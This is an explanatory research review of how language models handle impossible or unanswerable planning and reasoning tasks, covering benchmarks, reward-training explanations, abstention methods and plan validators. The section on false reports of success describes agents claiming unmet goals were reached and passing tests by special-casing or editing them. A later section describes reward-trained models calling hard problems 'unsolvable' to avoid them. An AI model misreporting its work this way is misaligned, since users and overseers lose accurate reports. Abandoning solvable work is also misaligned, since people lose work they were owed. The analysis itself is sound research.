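Another language model judged the responses. An explicit refusal counted as correct, and so did a request for clarification when information was missing. A response failed if it invented the missing facts, called a tool that didn't exist or went ahead as though nothing were wrong.

Sun and colleagues tested 12 models, three of them with reasoning switched on (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro). The table shows the percentage of cases that each of these three declined, with three other models for comparison.

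| Model | Reasoning | Unmeetable requirement | Missing information | Missing tool | Missing image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | default | 80 | 40 | 75 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | high | 65 | 43 | 65 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | default | 77 | 65 | 75 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | off | 74 | 56 | 72 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no setting listed | 72 | 19 | 16 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | not a reasoning model | 78 | 39 | 30 | 64 |

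GPT-5 did best overall, declining 71% of cases. But the results don't show a general advantage for reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning switched off, declined 60%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro at 57% or Gemini 3 Pro at 47%. When tools were missing, the three Gemini models scored similarly whether or not they were reasoning, and all scored far above GPT-4o. Differences between model families seem to matter at least as much as reasoning, although a proper test would run the same model with reasoning on and off.

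The high scores on unmeetable requirements are weaker evidence that models readily detect contradictions than Sun and colleagues suggest. The instructions for writing these queries asked for an explicit statement that the task could not be completed without the unavailable tool or data, so a model could often find the right answer in the question. It is more striking that GPT-5 still went ahead in a fifth of these cases.

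The low scores on missing information may be partly an effect of the prompt. The benchmark's standard planning prompt instructs the model to assume that the tools can fully solve the query and to describe values it doesn't have yet, for example as "the list of frames returned from Step 1". But when checking for missing information, the judge is instructed to treat a placeholder in place of a real value as a failure. If the unsolvable cases used the standard prompt, a model that wrote "the prefix from the phone call" lost a point for doing what the prompt required.

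### Why these tasks differ from proven impossibility

An unsolvable PDDL problem stays unsolvable unless somebody changes its files. Sun and colleagues compare their cases to a formal planning problem where the goal is to make tea but there is no cup. The comparison fits some of their cases better than others.

Missing information is a different kind of obstacle. For each prefix the user might have mentioned, there is a plan that types it into the profile, but no single plan works for every prefix. The agent should ask for the prefix, and the task is solvable once the user replies. An agent that told the user the task was impossible would be wrong, and might end a task it could have completed after asking one question. The same is true of a missing screenshot, which the user may have forgotten to attach.

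A missing tool is closer to the tea example, because the goal may be unreachable with the remaining tools. But nobody has proved this for the benchmark's cases, which have no formal model of what each tool can do. In the pizza example, the agent can still type, press keys and use keyboard shortcuts, and people can search Google Maps from a keyboard. The query also requires all interactions to go through registered handlers, which may or may not rule out using the keyboard this way. A model might therefore lose a point for proposing a keyboard workaround that would work.

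An agent that can't tell these situations apart will give poor advice even when it is right to stop. The user needs to change the goal if it is contradictory, answer a question if information is missing, and provide access if a tool is missing. The refusal rates count refusal as correct in all three cases, so they are not detection rates in the sense used for PDDL problems.

They also lack a matching false impossibility rate, because the scores on solvable tasks don't count refusals separately. The nearest substitute is a set of 300 cases in which a tool has just failed but the benchmark provides a replacement, so giving up is premature. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro never gave up, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 1% of cases, and all three switched to the replacement about three quarters of the time. These models evidently don't treat every setback as proof that a task is impossible. However, each case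 covers only the next step after a recorded failure, so the cases aren't closely comparable to the unsolvable tasks.

None of the models acted on the unsolvable tasks. They wrote a plan or a refusal in a single response, and nobody ran the plans. A model whose plan didn't mention the missing click tool might have noticed the problem as soon as it tried to click, or it might have falsely reported that it had found the pizza place.

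### Crafting without the ingredients

*Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024), a benchmark based on the crafting screen of the video game Minecraft, includes impossible tasks in which an agent actually takes actions. The agent has an inventory and must make a given item by moving ingredients into the right squares of a grid or smelting them in a furnace. To make a green bed, for example, it smelts a cactus into green dye and combines the dye with a white bed. The inventory also contains 4, 8 or 16 irrelevant items.

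In 17% of the tasks, the researchers removed key materials so that the agent could not make the item. For example, an agent without the cactus or any other source of green dye can't make the bed. It can say so by choosing an action called "impossible", which ends the attempt. This is the only correct response to an impossible task, and an agent that never chooses it continues until the 30-step limit. The agent can see its whole inventory, and every action has a predictable effect, so nothing about the missing material is hidden.

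A missing ingredient doesn't prove that an item can't be made, because the game has 634 recipes and another route may exist. Dagan and colleagues wrote a planner that searches the possible recipes for a given inventory. If it tries them all without finding a way to make the item, the item can't be made. But the planner stops after 30 seconds, and an unfinished search doesn't prove that the item is out of reach.

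Unlike Blocksworld, crafting also has dead ends, because taking a finished item out of the grid destroys its ingredients. An agent that uses its only plank on the wrong item may make a solvable task unsolvable. If it then correctly judges that it can no longer reach the goal and chooses "impossible", the benchmark still counts the answer as an error, because the original task was solvable. That is reasonable, since the agent caused the problem, but it means that some false claims of impossibility may reflect bad crafting rather than bad judgement. Identifying these cases would require running the planner again from the inventory the agent had when it gave up.

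Dagan and colleagues report that language models struggled with Plancraft's planning problems. For the impossible tasks, they summarize performance with an F1 score, which combines correct and incorrect uses of the "impossible" action:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false claims + missed cases).

The smaller test set has 117 tasks, of which 20 are impossible. An agent that recognizes 10 of the 20 and never gives up on a solvable task has an F1 of 0.67. So does an agent that recognizes 15 but also gives up on 10 of the 97 solvable tasks. The first has a detection rate of 50% and a false impossibility rate of zero, and the second has rates of 75% and 10%. A user might strongly prefer one of them, depending on whether wasted effort or abandoned work is worse, but their F1 scores are the same. An agent that calls every task impossible at the first step scores 0.29, so an agent can score well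 above zero without being able to tell impossible tasks from solvable ones.

### False reports of success

An agent that can't reach its goal may still report that it has. In the online tasks of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, an agent makes this claim when it submits without declaring the goal impossible. At most about a tenth of the missed unsolvable cases can have ended this way, since illegal actions ended the rest. This share is low largely because the rules end a task after an illegal action. In most software, a failed action returns an error message and the agent carries on, so it has more chances to discover the obstacle but also to claim success at the end.

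The results on solvable tasks suggest that agents whose actions were all legal often reported success falsely. With the ReAct design, the four models made 160 attempts at solvable tasks. In 53 of these, every action was legal, but only 37 reached the goal. One of the other 16 ran out of tool calls, and nearly all the rest must have chosen to stop with the goal unmet. If they all submitted their work as finished, about three in ten reports of success were false. A single call to check the current state could have revealed the mistake before the agent submitted. There is no obvious reason why agents that make this mistake on solvable tasks would avoid it on unsolvable ones.

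Tasks on real websites and computers would show how often this happens in practice, but benchmarks have rarely included impossible tasks. Dagan and colleagues compared 13 earlier sets of agent tasks and found impossible ones only in WebArena, where agents operate websites. Sun and colleagues drew some of their tasks from recordings of computer use. When a tool is missing, their judge can fail an agent for several reasons, including falsely claiming success, but they don't count false claims separately.

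Programming offers a cleaner measure. Suppose a specification asks for a function that rounds down, but the automatic tests expect it to round up. No program can satisfy both, so an agent that notices should report the conflict. If its code passes the tests, it has departed from the specification, perhaps by adding a special case for each test or by editing the tests. The share of such tasks that an agent passes without mentioning the conflict is a rate of false success, which can be measured without interpreting the agent's wording. Neither Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues provide such a rate for reasoning models. It would be especially useful for these models because they are the ones developers now trust with long programming tasks, and a user who sees every test pass has little reason to look further.

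## Why do models answer impossible problems, and can training change it?

The most common explanation is that training never rewards a model for saying that a problem has no solution. Developers usually train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result. If every training problem has a solution, "no solution exists" is always a wrong answer, and training makes the model less likely to give it.

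### Why "unsolvable" earns nothing

Suppose developers train a model only on solvable planning problems, and a plan validator gives a reward of 1 for a valid plan and 0 for any other response. If the model finds a valid plan for a hard problem 5% of the time, attempting a plan earns 0.05 on average, while answering "no plan exists" earns 0. Attempting a plan would still earn more on average if it succeeded only once in a thousand tries.

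The model doesn't have to calculate this, because the training method does. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model answers the same problem several times, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and answers with below-average rewards less likely. Suppose a model writes one valid plan, which earns a reward of 1, and six invalid plans and three statements that no plan exists, which all earn 0. The average reward is 0.1, so the valid plan is 0.9 above average and the other nine answers are 0.1 below.

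The three statements that no plan exists are penalized no more than the six invalid plans. But the invalid plans begin the same way as the valid one, with an attempt at a solution, so every success reinforces the habit of attempting one. The answer "No plan exists" is never rewarded. When the model later receives an unsolvable problem, it still attempts a solution, because that habit was rewarded in training.

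This explanation can't be complete, because models without reasoning training also answer impossible problems. These models almost never recognized an impossible Blocksworld goal, and they missed more than 90% of the unsolvable agent tasks.

### Other possible causes

A model may fail to discover that the problem is unsolvable. Showing that six pairs can't cross a river in a three-seat boat takes either a long search or a clever argument, and a model may manage neither. That would explain why the model doesn't know the answer, but not why it returns an invalid plan instead of reporting that it found none.

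Poor state tracking can explain that part. If a model loses track of where things are, it can mistake an invalid plan for a valid one, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on the river-crossing puzzle. This explanation is less convincing for o1-preview in Blocksworld, because the model solved nearly all the solvable problems of the same size.

A model may also defer to the prompt. A request for a plan suggests that a plan exists, and the PlanBench prompt also told the model to provide only a plan. If deference is the main cause, a different prompt should help a great deal, even without new training.

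### Does reasoning training make models less willing to abstain?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Some rest on a false premise, and others lack a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight when the question asks for its dose of a drug prescribed per kilogram. Another language model labelled whether each response abstained, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

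To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built on. The reasoning models were a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs and s1.1, which is based on Qwen 2.5 32B. They abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models often invented the missing facts. Letting s1.1 reason for longer helped it answer more of the solvable questions correctly, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for o1 were mixed.

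This comparison doesn't test the reward explanation directly, because both reasoning models learned by imitating written reasoning, not from rewards. Tülu 3 provides a better test, since its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Abstention fell after the last stage, which rewarded correct answers. But on questions with missing context, the sharpest drop came earlier, when the model learned from examples of good responses. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that few of those examples had missing context. Imitating examples that always contain an answer may therefore have a similar effect to rewarding only answers.

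Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested the effect of rewards more directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every question came with the instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. On a separate set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models gave it 1% of the time or less after training. The prompt explicitly allowed "I don't know", so deference to a request for an answer can't easily explain these rates.

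Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply to 85% of the unanswerable word problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely changed until 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. These results fit the reward explanation well, since changing which answers earned a reward changed the models' behaviour.

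### How far this applies to unsolvable plans

"I don't know" is a reasonable reply to an unanswerable question, which usually lacks a fact needed to answer it. The same reply doesn't count as detecting that a planning problem is unsolvable, because the problem already includes all the necessary information.

Noticing that information is missing and recognizing that a problem is unsolvable also take different skills. A careful reader can often see that a fact is missing, but proving that no plan exists may require a search or an invariant. Reasoning training can improve a model's ability to find such a proof. Reasoning models have generally done better than ordinary ones on provably unsolvable problems, such as the impossible Blocksworld goals and contradictory logic puzzles.

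The 24% drop in abstention is therefore weak evidence of how often a reasoning model will detect an unsolvable planning problem. Reasoning training seems to make models better at deriving a contradiction but less likely to question whether a request makes sense. Which effect matters more probably depends on how well hidden the contradiction is. The lesson about rewards is more likely to apply to planning, because training only on solvable planning problems also never rewards the answer "no plan exists".

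### Noticing a flaw and answering anyway

A model can also detect that something is wrong with a problem and still answer it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

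*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, May 2026) measured how often this happens. In one of its questions, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices. The model has to say how many slices are left, but the question doesn't say how many there were to begin with.

A language model read each chain of reasoning and judged whether the tested model had recognized that information was missing. Another check determined whether the tested model abstained in its final answer. Both judgements matched human labels about 96% of the time. The table shows how often each model noticed the missing information and how often it abstained, as percentages of the unanswerable questions.

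| Method | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B noticed | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B abstained | Qwen3-30B-Thinking noticed | Qwen3-30B-Thinking abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.3 | 18.6 | 52.9 | 21.1 |
| Prompt to check for missing information | 56.5 | 52.7 | 72.8 | 65.8 |
| Training with rewards for abstaining | 64.7 | 52.7 | 69.4 | 63.6 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |

Without any changes, both models abstained in only about 40% of the cases where they had noticed that something was missing. But for most of the unsupported answers, the judge found no sign that the model had noticed the problem. About a third of the R1 model's unsupported answers, and two fifths of Qwen3's, came after the model had noticed it. Even a passing doubt that the model soon dropped could count as noticing, so the model may have barely registered the problem in some of these cases.

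The prompt alone tripled Qwen3's abstention rate, working about as well as the simpler form of training. It told the model to check first whether it had all the necessary information and to say so if it didn't. The increase is good evidence that the wording of a request matters and that these models had some ability they didn't use by default.

Gu and colleagues got the best results with a method called Judge-Then-Solve. The model must first list what it knows, check whether anything is missing, and write either "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE". If it writes "UNANSWERABLE", it must stop reasoning and abstain. The researchers first taught the models this format with 1,091 examples. They then used GRPO to reward following the format, giving a final answer consistent with the verdict, and solving answerable questions or abstaining on unanswerable ones. The model lost a point for abstaining on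 an answerable question. A smaller adjustment discouraged long reasoning when the model failed to abstain on an unanswerable question.

After this training, the models abstained in more than 99% of the cases where they had detected a problem, partly because the format doesn't let a model reason further after it writes its verdict. Qwen3 still failed to detect the problem in 27% of cases, hardly better than with the prompt alone.

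The training also shortened the models' reasoning. On unanswerable questions, the R1 model had written about 2,600 tokens on average, compared with 1,700 on answerable ones, a pattern that earlier work on missing premises had called overthinking. Judge-Then-Solve reduced the average on unanswerable questions to about 350.

A similar method might suit planning problems with contradictory goals, because a model can check the goal before planning. It would suit a sliding-tile puzzle less well unless the model can apply the parity argument, because a model often can't determine in advance whether a search will fail.

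### Training on problems that have no solution

*Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, first published in December 2025, comes closer to planning. It introduces a dataset, UnsolvableQA, and a training method, UnsolvableRL. The training set has 348 solvable and 289 unsolvable problems, and the test set has 458 solvable and 441 unsolvable problems.

For the puzzles, programs generated the problems and proved which ones were unsolvable:

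- **Game24** asks for a way to combine several numbers to make 24. A program tries every combination with exact fractions.
- **Hamiltonian cycles and paths** are routes through a network that visit every point once. A logic solver confirms that no route exists, often because of a dead end or a disconnected part.
- **Hitori** is a puzzle about shading squares in a grid. A constraint solver checks every possible shading.
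- **Mazes** become unsolvable when the program puts a wall at a point that every route has to cross. A search then confirms that the exit is unreachable.

The researchers also used problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They had a DeepSeek reasoning model plan a contradiction and write a new problem around it. One of the new problems concerns the largest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1. That number is 5694, but the new problem adds a condition about remainders that it does not meet. A solver has to work through most of the original problem before the contradiction appears.

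These mathematics labels are less certain than the puzzle labels. A DeepSeek model checked each problem, and if it couldn't find the contradiction, the researchers showed it the intended one and asked again. They also checked the final test set by hand.

The mazes most resemble planning. The position in the maze is the state, each move is an action, and the exit is the goal. Finding a route through a network also involves choosing an order of steps. Hitori and the AIME problems resemble planning less.

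UnsolvableRL allows the model two ways to decline, and the prompt explains both. "Unsolvable" is a claim about the problem, whereas "beyond my capabilities" is only a claim about the model. The first three kinds of response earn fixed rewards:

- A correct solution earns 1.
- A wrong solution earns 0, whether or not the problem has one.
- "Unsolvable" earns 1 if it is true and loses 0.5 if it is false.

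The reward for answering "beyond my capabilities" depends on what share of the model's 12 answers to the same problem are correct. It is positive if that share is below a target and negative if it is above. The target starts at 40% and rises during training, so that the model keeps admitting its limits as its accuracy improves.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, before and after training. It also includes Gemini 3 Pro, which had no special training. All numbers are percentages.

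| Test | Qwen3-4B, solvable problems solved | Qwen3-4B, unsolvable problems detected | Gemini 3 Pro, solved | Gemini 3 Pro, detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game24 | 81.0 → 94.5 | 17.0 → 99.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Hamiltonian cycle | 37.5 → 41.1 | 57.0 → 94.5 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Hamiltonian path | 37.0 → 55.0 | 56.5 → 96.5 | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| Hitori | 34.5 → 63.5 | 6.5 → 94.5 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Easy mazes | 32.7 → 96.5 | 55.6 → 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.6 |
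| Hard mazes | 13.3 → 65.8 | 64.5 → 89.0 | 96.0 | 91.0 |
| AIME | 67.9 → 69.6 | 14.8 → 40.4 | 95.0 | 21.2 |
| Average | 43.4 → 69.4 | 38.8 → 87.5 | 97.4 | 84.1 |

The study doesn't report a false impossibility rate, but the rate can't exceed the share of solvable problems that the model failed to solve, because a model that solves a problem hasn't called it unsolvable. For the trained Qwen3-4B, that is at most 3.5% on easy mazes and 34.2% on hard ones. The model can therefore tell solvable mazes from unsolvable ones when the mazes are easy. Its 94.5% detection rate on Hamiltonian cycles is harder to interpret, because it failed to solve 59% of the solvable networks. It may have learned to look for dead ends and disconnected parts without becoming much better at finding routes.

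Gemini 3 Pro's results are also some of the best evidence that newer reasoning models can recognize simple unsolvable planning problems. It detected more than 90% of the blocked mazes and wrongly called at most 4% of the open ones unsolvable. Mazes are easy in one respect, because every reachable state is just a square on the map.

### Is the reward explanation right?

The researchers also trained models without any unsolvable problems, which further tests the reward explanation. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of solvable problems solved and the second is the detection rate. All the trained models received 120 training steps, fewer than the final version above.

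| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 23.0 / 41.7 | 43.4 / 38.8 | 15.9 / 34.6 |
| Solvable problems only, no penalty | 22.2 / 68.8 | 57.7 / 62.6 | 39.6 / 4.1 |
| Solvable problems only, with penalty | 26.5 / 4.2 | 65.2 / 44.4 | not reported |
| Both kinds of problem, with penalty | 24.2 / 74.2 | 62.6 / 81.5 | 40.1 / 46.3 |

As the reward explanation predicts, the Llama model solved more problems and almost stopped answering "unsolvable". But both Qwen models became much more likely to detect unsolvable problems, even though "unsolvable" had never earned them a reward. Qwen3-4B's detection rate on Game24 rose from 17% to 92%. Perhaps training led the Qwen models to complete more of their searches, and so to find more often that no solution existed. The reward for "beyond my capabilities" may also have contributed, since the researchers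 apparently kept it in these runs. Each version had only one training run, so some of the difference between models could be chance.

The effect of the penalty is clearer. When all the training problems are solvable, a false "unsolvable" loses half a point and a wrong solution loses nothing, so any solution scores better than "unsolvable". Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved none of the mazes but called 80% to 86% of the blocked ones unsolvable. After training with the penalty, it still solved none and no longer called any blocked maze unsolvable, so training had changed only what it said when it couldn't find a route.

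Rewards can therefore suppress correct "unsolvable" answers, but training on solvable problems doesn't always do so. The effect also seems to depend on what the model could do before training and how it learns to search.

### When "unsolvable" becomes a way to give up

Rewarding "unsolvable" creates the opposite risk, that a model will use it to avoid hard problems. The study includes a calculation that shows why. Let p be the probability that a problem is unsolvable, as far as the model can tell, and let s be the model's chance of solving it if it is solvable. A correct answer earns 1, and a false "unsolvable" earns r, which is zero or negative. The expected rewards are:

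- for attempting a solution, (1 − p)·s;
- for answering "unsolvable", p + (1 − p)·r.

An attempt is the better choice only if

p < (s − r) / (1 + s − r).

Suppose the model solves 10% of solvable problems of this kind. Without a penalty (r = 0), it scores higher by answering "unsolvable" whenever p is above 9%. With a penalty of half a point (r = −0.5), the threshold rises to 37.5%. If the model solved 90% of such problems, the thresholds would be 47% and 58%. A weak solver therefore gains from calling a problem unsolvable on much weaker evidence, which is how it comes to treat hard problems as impossible.

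A penalty of half a point doesn't fully remove this incentive. The training set has 100 open mazes and 59 blocked ones, so a model that called all of them unsolvable would gain 59 points and lose 50. Its net score of 9 would beat the zero it would get for failing at every maze. Qwen3-1.7B may have learned a similar strategy. After the full training, it solved none of the test mazes but detected 95% of the easy blocked ones and 79% of the hard ones. The study doesn't report how often it also called open mazes unsolvable, so these high detection rates may reflect little more than a tendency to call any maze unsolvable.

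A heavier penalty makes the model more cautious about answering "unsolvable", but it also detects fewer unsolvable problems. In short training runs with Qwen3-4B, raising the penalty from half a point to two points reduced the detection rate from 75.8% to 69.4%, while the share of solvable problems it solved rose by less than one percentage point.

The answer "beyond my capabilities" is meant to let a model admit that it can't solve a problem. The trained Qwen3-4B used it on 27% of the Hamiltonian cycle problems but never on the AIME problems, where it failed to solve 30% of the solvable ones and missed 60% of the contradictions. Offering this answer evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will recognize its own limits.

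The other training methods have drawbacks too. After Judge-Then-Solve, the R1 model declined 7.6% of answerable questions and Qwen3 declined 5.3%, though neither had declined any before. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, making half the training problems unanswerable reduced a Llama model's accuracy on answerable ones from 36% to 25%. Even with the 10% mix, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%. Faulty labels may have contributed, because the two researchers who reviewed a sample of the altered questions judged only 87% of them unanswerable. The rest would have taught the model to decline questions it could have answered.

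### Do the gains transfer?

A model that has learned to recognize that blocked mazes are unsolvable may not recognize the same of a delivery problem with too little fuel. The results on transfer look encouraging, but most don't include how often models wrongly call solvable problems unsolvable.

Shi and colleagues trained their models only on mathematics and then asked them factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all the aliens live. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied "I don't know" to 99% of them, compared with 9% after ordinary training. The researchers conclude that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But all the answerable questions in the experiment were mathematical, so a model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%.

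Gu and colleagues used a better design that included answerable questions in the tests on history, science and medicine. But their main results combine these subjects with mathematics questions like those used in training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new subjects.

For UnsolvableRL, the researchers tested the trained model on two kinds of puzzle that were not in the training set, Zebra Logic and the 8-puzzle. On Zebra Logic, training raised the share of unsolvable puzzles that Qwen3-4B detected from 69% to 87%. But the trained model solved only 8.8% of the solvable puzzles, so it may have called most of those unsolvable as well. On the 8-puzzle, which is closer to planning, it still detected only 15.8% of the unsolvable cases. Training on blocked mazes and contradictory grids evidently did little to help the model discover the parity rule that determines whether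 an 8-puzzle can be solved.

Larger models without this training did much better on the 8-puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro detected 97% of the unsolvable arrangements and GPT-5.1, at low reasoning effort, detected 98%. Both may have known the parity rule, which is easy to apply once a solver remembers it. But Gemini solved only 44% of the solvable arrangements and GPT-5.1 only 29%, and the study doesn't report how many of the others they called impossible.

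## How far can a user trust a model's plan, or its claim that no plan exists?

Someone who asks a model for a plan usually doesn't know whether the problem has a solution. The model may return a plan that doesn't work, or wrongly report that no plan exists. A program can check a plan quickly if someone has written a correct formal description of the problem. Checking a claim that no plan exists requires a complete planner or a certificate of unsolvability, and most users have neither.

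### What a plan validator can catch

A user can run each plan through a validator such as VAL, which rejects invalid plans however persuasive the model's argument for them. This check matters more as unsolvable problems become more common. At o1-preview's rates in ordinary Blocksworld, about 92% of its plans would be valid if one problem in ten were unsolvable, but only about 64% if half were.

VAL can't check the answer "no plan exists" because there is no plan to run, but a single valid plan is enough to refute it. The user can give the same PDDL files to a complete planner, which finds a plan whenever one exists if it has enough time and memory. If the planner finds a plan that VAL accepts, the model was wrong. If the planner exhausts the search without finding a plan, the model was right, unless the planner has a bug. A certificate can confirm the planner's result. If the planner runs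 out of time, the user still doesn't know whether a plan exists. A second language model can't replace the planner because, as Corrêa and colleagues point out, language models are not complete planners. It may fail to find a plan only because the problem is hard.

A validator also depends on its formal model. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) describes a plan that has passed VAL as "guaranteed correct by its model", so the guarantee holds only relative to that model. If the domain file for a delivery van leaves out fuel, VAL will accept a plan that strands the van halfway.

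### How often is "no plan exists" correct?

A user who can't run a complete planner has to judge a claim that no plan exists by the model's record on similar problems. The table applies the earlier formula for the share of "no plan exists" answers that are correct, d·u / (d·u + f·(1 − u)), to several test results. Here d is the detection rate, f is the false impossibility rate and u is the share of problems that are unsolvable. The results are only illustrations, since o1-preview dates from 2024 and a user's problems will differ from the ones in the tests.

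| Model and test | d | f | Correct if 1 in 100 is unsolvable | Correct if 1 in 10 is | Correct if half are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, obfuscated Blocksworld | 16% | 11.5% | 1% | 13% | 58% |
| o1-preview, Blocksworld | 27% | at most 0.5% | at least 35% | at least 86% | at least 98% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, hard mazes | 91% | at most 4% | at least 19% | at least 72% | at least 96% |
| Four models without reasoning training, five domains | 8.9% | 0.07% | 56% | 93% | 99% |

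o1-preview made no false claims on 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems, but a model with a small error rate could do the same. If the true rate were 0.5%, the chance of no false claims in 600 problems would be 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%, and higher rates would make it even less likely. So 0.5% is a reasonable upper limit for f. Putting f = 0 into the formula would make every "no plan exists" answer correct, which 600 problems are too few to establish.

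The limit for Gemini 3 Pro is simply the share of open mazes that it failed to solve.

In the last row, f is estimated from a single false claim in the results of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.33%, which would lower the 93% in the table to 75%.

The formula also implies that when a model answers "no plan exists," the odds that the problem is unsolvable are multiplied by d/f. For o1-preview on obfuscated problems, d/f is 1.4, so odds of 1 to 9 become 1.4 to 9, and the user learns almost nothing. For the four models without reasoning training, d/f is 128. Those models missed more than nine in ten unsolvable tasks, but they almost never called a solvable task impossible, so their rare claims of impossibility may deserve more trust than Gemini's.

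A plan from a model with a low detection rate is weak evidence that the problem is solvable. Suppose again that one Blocksworld problem in ten is unsolvable. Then 7.5% of the problems that o1-preview doesn't call impossible are unsolvable, compared with 10% of all the problems.

How sure a user needs to be that no plan exists depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let A be the harm from giving up on a solvable problem and W the harm from continuing to work on an unsolvable one. Accepting a model's claim that no plan exists is better if the claim's chance of being correct is above A/(A + W). If giving up wrongly is twenty times as bad as wasted work, the threshold is about 95%. None of the results in the table guarantees that level of reliability when one problem in ten is unsolvable.

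### Systems that return only checked plans

A developer can build the validator into the system, so users never see an invalid plan. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* proposed such a design, called LLM-Modulo. A language model generates a plan, and programs called critics check it. If any critic finds a fault, a controller collects the critics' feedback and prompts the model for another plan. For PDDL problems, VAL can serve as the critic that checks correctness.

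This helps a lot on solvable problems. With feedback from VAL, language models before o1 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds, but only about 10% of obfuscated ones. Valmeekam and colleagues later tested o1-preview in the same kind of loop on their 110 larger Blocksworld problems, which need at least 20 steps. The share it solved rose from 24% to 98% after seven rounds.

On an unsolvable problem, the critics correctly reject every plan, and the model keeps suggesting new ones until it reaches the limit on rounds. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) sets this limit at ten. The first critic in its system checks only whether a response has the required format. A correct answer that no plan exists would presumably fail this check, and the controller would ask the model to try again.

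Running out of rounds doesn't prove that a problem is unsolvable, because models often run out of rounds on solvable problems too. Gundawar and colleagues tested the loop on travel-planning requests that people can solve. After ten rounds, GPT-4o had an acceptable itinerary for 24% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 25%. In the experiment with long Blocksworld problems, all of which were solvable, o1-mini had solved 10% after four rounds, when the researchers ended the test because it was barely improving.

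An exhausted budget can still be evidence, and how strong it is depends on the solver. The loop always fails on unsolvable problems. If it solves a share s of solvable ones, the share of its failures that come from unsolvable problems is

u / (u + (1 − u)·(1 − s)).

Suppose one problem in ten is unsolvable. At o1-preview's success rate on the long Blocksworld problems, 86% of failures would come from unsolvable problems. At o1-mini's rate, only 11% would, barely above the 10% base rate. The figure for o1-preview drops to 16% in Sokoban, where it solved only 44% of the problems in the loop. A user can therefore draw a conclusion from a failed search only if they know how often the system succeeds on similar solvable problems.

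Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also recommend that a validator intercept each inapplicable action before an agent carries it out. In their environment, this would make every illegal action a recoverable error, but they leave open whether agents would recover. On an impossible task, the agent might just fail more slowly. If the destination city has no truck, for example, a validator would let the agent fly the parcel there and then reject every attempt to take it further. Repeated rejections could exhaust the agent's budget. For agents with a critic, each rejected proposal used up part of the budget, so 15% of attempts at solvable tasks ended with the budget exhausted, compared with 0.6% without a critic.

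One remedy is to run a complete planner on the same files while the model suggests plans, and stop when either the model produces a valid plan or the planner proves that none exists. This works only if a planner can read the problem. LLM-Modulo uses critics instead of planners partly because planners restrict what a problem may contain. A critic can be any program that checks some aspect of a plan, such as its cost. A set of critics can reject every bad plan but may still be unable to prove that no good one exists.

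### Translating the problem for a planner

Most people describe their problems in ordinary language, which a classical planner can't read. A language model can translate the description into PDDL and leave the search to the planner. Valmeekam and colleagues note that this would cost a fraction of what a reasoning model does, and unlike an LLM-Modulo loop, it can prove that no plan exists. But the proof applies to the PDDL files, and a mistake in translation can change whether the problem has a solution.

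Such a mistake can be as small as one missing effect. Suppose a translation of Blocksworld leaves out that putting a block down empties the hand. After the first put-down, the hand is neither empty nor holding anything, so no action is applicable. The planner will then prove that a tower of four blocks can't be rebuilt in reverse order, which is false for the real problem.

An omission can also make an impossible problem solvable. The four-block tower with the goal "c on d and d on c" is impossible, but a translation might leave out that unstacking x from y makes "x is on y" false. The planner then takes the tower apart, puts d on c, and reaches the goal in eight steps, because the files still list c as being on d. VAL accepts this plan because it checks it against the same faulty files.

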